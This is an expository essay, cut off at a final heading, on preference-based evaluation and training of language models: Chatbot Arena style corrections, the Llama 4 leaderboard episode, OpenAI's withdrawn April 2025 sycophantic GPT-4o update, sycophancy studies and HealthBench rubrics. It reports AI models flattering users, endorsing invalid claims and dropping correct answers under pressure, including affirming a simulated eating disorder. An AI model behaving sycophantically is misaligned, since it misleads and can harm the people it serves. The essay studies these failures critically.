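In August 2024, people were asking why the small GPT-4o mini ranked so high on Arena and Anthropic's Claude models so low. *Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, tested whether length and formatting explained these rankings. The 2020 summary project had similarly corrected for length alone.

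The researchers measured four things in every response: its length in tokens, and its number of headings, bold phrases and lists. For each pair, they divided the difference between the two responses by their total. By this measure, responses of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, and responses of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. They then normalized the results, so that the four features could be compared, and added them to the Bradley–Terry formula:

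P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + g₁ × length + g₂ × lists + g₃ × headings + g₄ × bold)))

Fitting this to the votes gives the model scores (r) and the style coefficients (g) together. The fit can separate the two because each model's responses vary in length. If models tend to do better in battles where their response is the longer one, the length coefficient goes up.

The last column below shows what each coefficient would mean for two models with equal scores, if one unit is a standard deviation, the usual choice:

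| Feature | Coefficient | Votes for the response with one unit more |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% |
| Headings | 0.024 | 50.6% |
| Bold phrases | 0.019 | 50.5% |

Length mattered far more than the other style features. When the researchers left it out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because longer responses tend to contain more lists. Much of the apparent appeal of lists was therefore associated with length.

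Suppose a model beats a rival 60% of the time, and its responses are typically one unit longer. Its lead is about 70 points. Length accounts for 43 of them, which leaves 27, or a win rate of 54% at equal length. Corrections of this size changed the overall ranking considerably:

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
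| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four of these models shared sixth place before the correction and were up to 14 places apart afterward. LMSYS's summary lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but with both corrections the model stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts. ChatGPT-4o kept first place, so style can't have been the only reason it ranked first.

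### A bias, or part of a good answer?

These results may mean that voters are easily impressed. A longer response looks as if more work went into it, and bold headings make a response look organized even when the text beneath them is wrong. If so, the ranking corrected for style is fairer, and developers who train on uncorrected votes will get models that pad their responses.

But presentation can also help the reader. A student may learn the causes of inflation more easily from a numbered list than from a solid paragraph. A worked example makes an explanation longer, and often better. If length and formatting improve a response in this way, the correction takes away credit that the model deserves.

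The regression can't separate padding from useful detail, because its coefficient for length is an average over both. LMSYS acknowledges that length may go along with quality, and gives the example of a reasoning question, where a worked-out answer is both longer and more likely to be right. A model whose responses are longer because they show its reasoning would lose points for that length. The corrected score is best read as a prediction of how the model would do against responses similar in style to its own.

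A stronger test would be an experiment that showed some voters an explanation of inflation as plain paragraphs and others the same words with headings and bold text, so that any difference in votes would come from the formatting. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials. Even a clear result would show only that formatting wins votes. To find out whether formatting makes a response better, researchers would also have to test whether people understood or remembered more from the formatted version.

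The right way to treat style probably depends on the task. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style affected votes differently in web search than in ordinary chat. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it went back to showing uncorrected scores by default for search while it studied the question. For text, images, search and documents, Arena publishes rankings with and without the correction.

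Some effects are much easier to call biases than the effect of length. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These voters favored the response on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added both effects to the regression, as it had done with length. Removing the effect of position is uncontroversial because nobody thinks a response is better for being on the left. Adjusting for length uses the same mathematics but needs a different justification.

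The list of style features could also keep growing. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and five levels of tone, from very negative to very positive. A positive tone raises the same difficulty as length, since LMArena notes that positive responses may also be better.

### The Llama 4 that voters saw

A developer who knows what voters like can also train a model to produce it. In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models. The mid-sized one, Maverick, quickly took second place on the site behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported. But voters had seen a different version from the one that anyone could download. It was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had "optimized for conversationality", according to Slashdot's *Meta Got Caught Gaming AI Benchmarks* (2025).

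LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for people to inspect and added the downloadable version to the site. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that Meta had customized the experimental model to appeal to people (Willison, 2025). heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta replied that it tries out many versions.

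The downloadable Maverick did much worse, ranking below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* includes a user's post that puts the model in 32nd place.

Voters did prefer the experimental version when they compared it with other models without knowing the names. Meta was at fault for advertising one model with another model's score. The episode suggests that tuning a model for conversation can raise its rank by about 30 places, though the two versions may have differed in other ways.

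### Testing many versions and publishing one

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected random comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and identified 27 unreleased Meta models in the main arena, all shortly before Llama 4 came out. They also found 10 from Google and none from universities. A developer could test such versions anonymously, see their scores, and publish only the best. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

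Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because every score contains some luck and the highest probably belongs to a lucky version. Cohere demonstrated this by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. When it entered two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

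Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. This doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but one part of their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while another reports about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that such numbers depend entirely on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

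Arena's figure is plausible if only luck is involved. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score is typically off by about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. Picking the best of 20 versions would gain 50 points only if the versions' scores typically differed from their average by about 27 points. That is far more than luck would produce, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences in how much voters liked the versions.

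New votes correct only the part of a version's lead that came from luck. Adding 24,000 votes to the original 3,000 shrinks an 11-point error to about 1 point, but a version that voters really do prefer keeps its lead. Arena considers this good because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. In another post, LMArena welcomed the use of its tests and data to fit models to the preferences of millions of people. But if the winning version is merely chattier, as the experimental Maverick may have been, choosing it by votes is a form of over-optimization, with the public's votes in place of a reward model's scores.

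Developers can also train their models on data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all its data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had received 30% between them. The researchers then trained a small model on mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when the share was 70%. The model improved little on other tasks.

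Arena replied that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't show with certainty how people would vote. The researchers had chosen the test because its rankings closely match the site's. That match may not hold for a model trained specifically on the site's data, so the effect on real votes is uncertain.

Arena also denied having an "unstated policy" that favored large companies. LMSYS (2024) had published rules in March 2024 that let developers test unreleased models anonymously and receive the results privately. But Arena also promised in its reply to "explicitly state" that everyone could test several versions, so smaller developers may well not have known that they could.

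### The rules and the ranking in late 2026

Arena has changed several rules since then. A developer who wants a score listed before a model's release must confirm in writing that the public will get an identical model. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* adds that the model must remain available for at least 30 days, and that Arena will remove it from the ranking if the released version differs. The experimental Maverick would have broken these rules. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked the score of any model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

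Above all, Singh and colleagues demanded that Arena publish every score, including those of versions that developers decide not to release. They also suggested limiting developers to about three private versions at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Developers may still test several versions, subject to capacity, and Arena still reports those results only to them.

The site has become a large business. In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Its annualized revenue had reached $100 million, which *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) attributes to a paid evaluation service. Developers are the obvious customers, so Arena has a financial reason to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks.

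The top models in the text ranking now have very similar scores. In the first week of September 2026, according to 凤凰网, Claude Fable 5 led with 1,507 points (±5), and Claude Opus 4.6, which had been on the site since February, had 1,505 (±4). The top ten were within about 15 points of each other, so the leader would beat the tenth model only about 52% of the time. Even the 11 points that Arena attributes to lucky selection would account for most of that gap.

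Votes on everyday prompts may no longer separate the best models. If two responses both explain inflation correctly and clearly, the voter has little but style to judge. In November 2025, Arena introduced a separate ranking for the 5.5% of prompts that require the most specific knowledge and reasoning, and it reports that this ranking separates models more sharply. Since June 2026, it has also ranked models on longer tasks, partly by what users do, such as downloading the resulting file or correcting the model. Other researchers have applied the voting format to specialized work. *DSArena* (2026) has people compare complete data-analysis reports and give reasons for their votes, which may show whether they were judging the analysis or the layout.

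The ranking also can't show whether people find the responses good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of voters who said both responses were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with plenty of votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But among voters who picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share stayed flat.

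Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple model. A voter rejects both responses if neither reaches the lowest quality they will accept. When better language models raise that standard, voters reject more pairs, but they can still tell which response is better. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than those who arrived in 2023.

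Harder prompts could produce the same pattern. The rise remained when the researchers compared prompts of similar difficulty, language and subject, but they had only labels for these, not the prompts themselves. They also identified voters by network address, which several people can share.

The models improved greatly over the same period. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would have scored 78% against one from May 2023. Yet voters called both responses bad in 20.6% of comparisons in August 2024, up from 19.4% in May 2023.

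## Approval from users: the April 2025 ChatGPT update

ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are usually judging a single response, unlike Chatbot Arena's voters, who always see two. They have no second response to show them what the first left out. But they made the request themselves, so they don't have to guess what someone else wanted, and OpenAI doesn't have to pay them for the rating. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on these ratings, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

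Researchers call this behavior sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) uses the term for a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. The word "unwanted" excludes cases where the model agrees with someone who is right.

### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. The company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that the model wasn't behaving as they had intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday, April 28, they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according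 to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI reported that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder, described embracing hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations to celebrate this. ChatGPT wrote them, and someone who really had the disorder might well have clicked thumbs-up.

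### How an extra signal can tip the balance

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behavior (the Model Spec), and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

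OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan that forgets to include rent. One response points this out and the other praises the plan:

| Response | Primary score | Thumbs score | Total with 30% weight on thumbs | Total with 50% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the rent | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
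| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The primary signal is higher for the honest response by the same amount with both sets of weights, but its share of the total changes. If a model that initially wrote both responses equally often were trained to the optimum with the KL penalty from the 2020 summary project (β = 0.05), it would mention the rent 80% of the time with the first set of weights and 5% of the time with the second.

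OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much of the flattery came from that signal rather than the other changes. OpenAI also said that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. In the first account, which Willison found "relatively thin", OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down data only as something it routinely used.

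### What each check showed before release

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Small live tests | Clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talking to the model at length | Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off |
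| Tests for sycophancy | Nothing, because the release process had none | None |

The live tests were unlikely to catch the problem because they measured approval partly by the same kind of click that OpenAI had just added to training. A model trained successfully on those clicks should do well on such tests. The 2019 summary project had a similar flaw because the same pool of annotators both trained and evaluated the model. The live tests could show whether users hated the new version, but not whether they liked it for the wrong reasons.

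The expert testers could object to something that no test covered, but they didn't explicitly name sycophancy either. Some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but hadn't included any of this in its release checks.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few testers' unease. It released the model because the users who had tried it responded well, and later described this decision as "the wrong call". OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have similar misgivings about versions that turn out fine, so it is hard to judge how clear a warning their comments seemed at the time, even though they look clear in hindsight.

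OpenAI then changed its procedure so that problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, could block a release even if live tests looked good and the only evidence was a tester's impression. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give early feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also said it was revising how it used feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not say it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

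### How strongly people favor agreement

Well before the update, researchers suspected that human feedback encouraged sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had GPT-4 describe how the two responses differed on 23 features in each of 15,000 helpfulness comparisons made by Anthropic's crowdworkers. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of a win. The effect was modest, since no feature changed the chance by more than about 6 percentage points, and the workers also favored truthful responses.

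In a second experiment, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote responses that either corrected them or convincingly agreed with them. To make the agreeing responses especially persuasive, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that also explained the mistake above the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. People also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

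Those people didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, and they couldn't look anything up. The experiment therefore shows how often people are fooled by a well-written falsehood, not how much they enjoy hearing that they are right, which is the greater worry with thumbs-up clicks.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, come closer to that question. The researchers, at Meta, had a language model score responses from 0 (a strong challenge to what the user said) to 6 (explicit validation). It did this for three collections of human choices:

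| Source of the choices | Preferred response agreed more | Equal | Preferred response agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and some of it is justified. When a user's factual claim was valid, both Anthropic's workers and Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable response by about 14 points. But Chatbot Arena's voters favored it by even more, 23.4 points, when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. In Community Alignment, raters slightly favored the less agreeable response to such claims.

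Chatbot Arena's voters most resemble the people who click thumbs-up in ChatGPT, because they judge responses to their own claims. Among these voters, the advantage of agreement rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, while among Anthropic's paid workers it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. People may want agreement most when the matter is personal, but this evidence isn't firm, because the two responses on Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, and the more agreeable model may also be better in other ways.

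### What agreement does to people's judgment

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sycophancy changes what people think as well as pleasing them. In one of the paper's three experiments, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version took the participant's side and the other didn't.

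Participants who talked to the sycophantic version rated its responses about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. On seven-point scales, they also rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and half a point lower on willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects on judgment were larger in the other two experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma adapted from a Reddit post and read a reply to it. Many participants called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair". A developer who saw only the quality ratings would have concluded that it gave better advice.

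However, the model that didn't take the participant's side was instructed to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). This weakens the comparison, because few people would enjoy such replies, and the criticism may have moved participants' opinions as much as the flattery did. The researchers didn't include a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

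*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's point of view less, than those who talked to the neutral one. So part of the effect Cheng and colleagues measured probably came from their critical chatbot persuading people that they were at fault.

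Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned a chatbot had up to 12 conversations with it, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm. People with the sycophantic chatbot found it more helpful and felt more understood than people with the neutral one. They showed no measurable gain in intellectual humility, and they ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The researchers had classed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure before the study began.

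These results raise doubts about OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The sycophantic chatbot kept its lead for all three weeks, and people increasingly felt that it understood them. Users may be just as pleased with flattery later as they were at first, so asking them later whether they are satisfied can still reward it. To learn whether the advice had helped, a developer would need to ask about something outside the chat, such as whether the friendship survived.

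In a further experiment, 500 people tried three unlabeled chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Hall and Hart (2026) found a similar split among 438 people who discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot, according to the Korean site Prism Agenda. Participants liked a validating chatbot more and wanted to use it again, but those who talked to a challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. A chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effects as the validating one.

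### When warmth is the right response

Users' clicks still have some value. A user knows whether a recipe worked or a letter had the right tone, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

Some people also need affirmation. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of why LGBTQ+ people do or don't ask chatbots for personal advice, a transgender participant would use one because looking for affirming resources elsewhere could be slow and disheartening, and could even involve transphobia. Participants who valued a chatbot's agreeableness often lacked comparable support from people. Others disliked this agreeableness, and one warned that a chatbot that says only what people want to hear would never question their behavior. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users said validation from ChatGPT had helped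 their mental health, while others no longer knew which of its responses to believe.

Cheng and colleagues gave some participants replies in the tone of a close friend and others the same content in a machine-like style. Whether the reply endorsed what people had done affected how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, but its tone made no significant difference. A chatbot could therefore be warm to someone after a quarrel and still suggest that they apologize.

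Training a model to do this is harder than writing one such reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and others showing that training language models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Thumbs-up ratings add to the difficulty, because a user may give one for a reply's kindness or for its agreement with them.

### Measuring and reducing sycophancy in late 2026

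Most tests change something about the user that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a stated opinion, and check whether the answer changes. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran several such tests on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They compared its ordinary behavior with versions that had instructions to be objective or strongly sycophantic:

| Test | Objective | Ordinary | Strongly sycophantic |
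|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's stated view on research questions (50% is neutral) | 54.8% | 71.7% | 89.5% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a situation | 20.3% | 50.5% | 71.6% |
| Tells both sides of the same conflict that they are not at fault | 19.4% | 24.6% | 62.7% |
| Gives more positive feedback if the user says they like the work (50% is neutral) | 65.2% | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| Still correct after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |

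The ordinary model was already quite sycophantic, and on feedback it was slightly more so than the version instructed to flatter. A single score would hide such differences. All the versions did about equally well on questions without user pressure, so the instructions had changed how the model treated people without changing what it knew.

Two hundred people then discussed topics such as a four-day workweek with one of these versions or a mildly sycophantic one. They gave the objective version an average of 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary model. The sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary one. A developer training on such ratings would therefore have little reason to add flattery to this model, but would have a reason to keep what was already there. Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether people disliked the disagreement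 itself or the way the objective version expressed it. They also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so nobody in the study knowingly chose a wrong answer over a right one.

Tests of this kind can also penalize a model for agreeing when it should agree. In their SycoDrift test, Bhattacharjee and colleagues labeled each user's claim in advance, for example as invalid or contested. They count a response as sycophantic only if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. Their automatic grader matched human verdicts on about 92% of examples.

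Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation with a person also raised it, even when a different person asked the question, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. These results are awkward for OpenAI because its first account of the April update offered more personalization as part of the remedy.

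The easiest way to reduce sycophancy is to give the model instructions, as the objective version of GPT-5.4-mini shows. Prism Agenda reports that in a simulation at Georgia Tech, telling a chatbot not to simply agree cut the number of responses that went along with a user's delusions by 73.8%. Developers also try to train sycophancy out of models, and OpenAI's human reviewers were working in 2026 to reduce it in ChatGPT. Without collecting new human choices, Sharma and colleagues had earlier made a reward model favor sycophantic responses less by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored.

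Replacing users' clicks with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that sound desirable but might lead a judge to reward agreement, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions either emphasized or played down each value. After 1,000 training steps, emphasizing the values had raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with playing them down. Values picked at random, however, had mixed effects, with some increasing inappropriate agreement and others reducing it.

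## Writing the criteria down: HealthBench and rubric scoring

A thumbs-up doesn't show what the user liked about a reply. A rubric deals with this by listing beforehand what a good response should contain and avoid, with points for each item. OpenAI had asked annotators the same yes-or-no questions about InstructGPT's responses to every prompt. In the newer approach, experts write separate criteria for each prompt, and a language model checks whether the response meets them.

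### Scoring an answer about insulin

In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of 5,000 conversations about health. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, who wrote more than 48,000 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. About 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% concern accuracy. The rest cover awareness of context, communication and following instructions.

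Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a public version of the test, explains the scoring with an example conversation. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants to start her on insulin, but she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. The guide's sample response meets all four positive criteria and neither of the two negative ones. The table compares it with two hypothetical responses. One covers everything but invents some clinical information, and the other is accurate but doesn't mention needles or dosing.

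| Criterion | Points | Sample response | Complete, with an invention | Accurate, with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives instructions for monitoring safety | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Recommends asking a professional about dosing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
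| Is too technical | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 22 | 14 | 12 |
| Score | | 100% | 64% | 55% |

For each criterion, a judge model reads the conversation and the response, and marks whether the response meets the criterion. A program then adds up the points for the criteria that were met and divides by the total of the positive points available, which is 22 here. A response earns no points for avoiding a fault, and a bad enough response can score below zero.

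The response with invented information scores higher than the accurate one because of the point values someone chose. Even if the rubric deducted 10 points for inventing information, the most that HealthBench allows, the two would only tie. A patient might well prefer the accurate answer, even with its gaps.

### Do physicians agree on what a response contains?

Physicians can disagree even about whether a response meets one criterion, which sounds much easier to decide than how good the response is. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 single-criterion decisions by 186 physicians. In nearly all cases, two physicians had judged the same response against the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

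Much of the 77.5% agreement could be due to chance, because the physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people answering at random in that proportion would agree about 65% of the time. Corrected for chance, the physicians' agreement (kappa) is about 0.36, lower than the 0.45 for the contractors who ranked whole responses for InstructGPT. This comparison is rough because the tasks were very different and kappa tends to be low when one answer is much more common. Still, it provides no evidence that splitting quality into criteria made the experts more consistent.

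The model grader did about as well as a physician. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, HealthBench's developers reported agreement of 55% to 75% both between physicians and between physicians and the model. These figures are probably lower than 77.5% because they are macro F1 scores, which give "met" and "not met" equal weight even though "met" is far more common. On that measure, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, while physicians scored 0.57 to 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme.

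All these decisions concerned only 34 broad criteria that apply to many conversations. Physicians may agree more about narrow criteria, such as whether a response mentions checking blood sugar before meals.

Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. No physician judged the same case twice, so the share due to chance is unknown.

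Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. When the only uncertainty was medical, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases, so they seem to cope well with open medical questions but less well with unclear requests. Malaviya and colleagues had similarly found that agreement tended to rise when judges knew more about the person asking. But missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the physicians' disagreement.

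A rubric sets in advance how much each quality counts, while annotators who rank responses must decide this each time. The rubric gives much less help in deciding whether a response has a given quality.

### Scores since 2025

HealthBench's first results suggested that models already wrote better answers than physicians. Physicians working alone scored 13%. They scored 31% when they could edit responses from September 2024 models, and 48% when they could edit responses from April 2025 models, which scored 49% on their own.

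The 13% probably reflects the format as well as medical skill. A busy doctor may answer the main question in a few sentences, which earns little credit under a rubric with so many criteria for completeness. The comparison shows that models cover more of the listed points, which doesn't necessarily mean they give better medical advice.

Later scores also depend on who does the grading. In this table, the scores in the middle column come from a chart by OpenAI. Those in the last column come from Inspect Evals, which used the smaller GPT-4o-mini as judge and, except for GPT-4o, only 250 conversations:

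| Model | OpenAI | Inspect Evals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 32% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 39.8% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | | 50.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | | 44.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | 41.5% |

The two scores for o3 differ by about nine points, which is too much for the smaller sample to explain. On a harder set of conversations, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2% in the original paper and 20.5% in the rerun. Inspect Evals found that three small judge models did not differ significantly in how well they matched physicians. But two judges can match physicians equally often even if one gives higher scores, so scores from different judges aren't comparable.

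Newer tests concentrate on mental health. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) is a clinician-reviewed subset of HealthBench that uses judge models from several companies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a separate test that the company built with more than 80 licensed experts. The test extends beyond emergencies to topics like everyday stress and difficult relationships, where the right response is harder to specify.

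### Turning the checklist into a reward

A rubric score is a number, so developers can also train a model to increase it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for questions in medicine and science. They hoped to avoid the bias toward length and formatting that reward models can learn from comparisons.

The researchers gave a language model a good reference answer to each prompt and had it write 7 to 20 criteria, each labeled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version of the method, these labels were worth 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 points. Suppose the rubric for explaining inflation has one criterion of each kind: defining it (essential), giving a cause (important), adding an everyday example (optional), and not confusing it with a single price rise (pitfall). A response that omits only the example scores 2.6 out of 2.9, or 90%. Unlike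 HealthBench, this rubric gives points for avoiding a mistake, so a blank response would score 31%.

In another version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. During training, the model wrote 16 responses to each prompt and became more likely to write those that scored above the group's average. The researchers compared several ways of training the same 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,000 HealthBench conversations they had held back:

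| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| A judge's overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

A rubric helped about as much as a reference answer, and using both worked best. Physicians' rubrics had no clear advantage over those a model derived from good answers. The HealthBench gain may partly reflect a match between training and evaluation, since HealthBench is itself a rubric test and GPT-4o-mini judged the responses in both. Bansal and colleagues had found that an evaluation can favor models trained with the same format. The rubric-trained model also made a relative gain of up to 7% on a multiple-choice science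 test, which is smaller but harder to explain by matching formats.

None of these methods used a reward model trained on human comparisons. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares checklists with such models and reaches the conclusion in its title. Its checklists have narrow, objective requirements because rewarding a bad response often does more harm in training than failing to reward a good one.

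Gunjal and colleagues also compared rubric scores with a form of expert preference. They paired answers that practitioners had approved with altered versions and had models of various sizes score both. Every model gave the approved answer the higher score more often when it had the rubric, and the smaller models improved most. A rubric can therefore help a model predict which response experts prefer.

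Developers also use rubrics for tasks where a program can already check the final answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalize false steps in a mathematical argument, which a check of the final answer alone would miss.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

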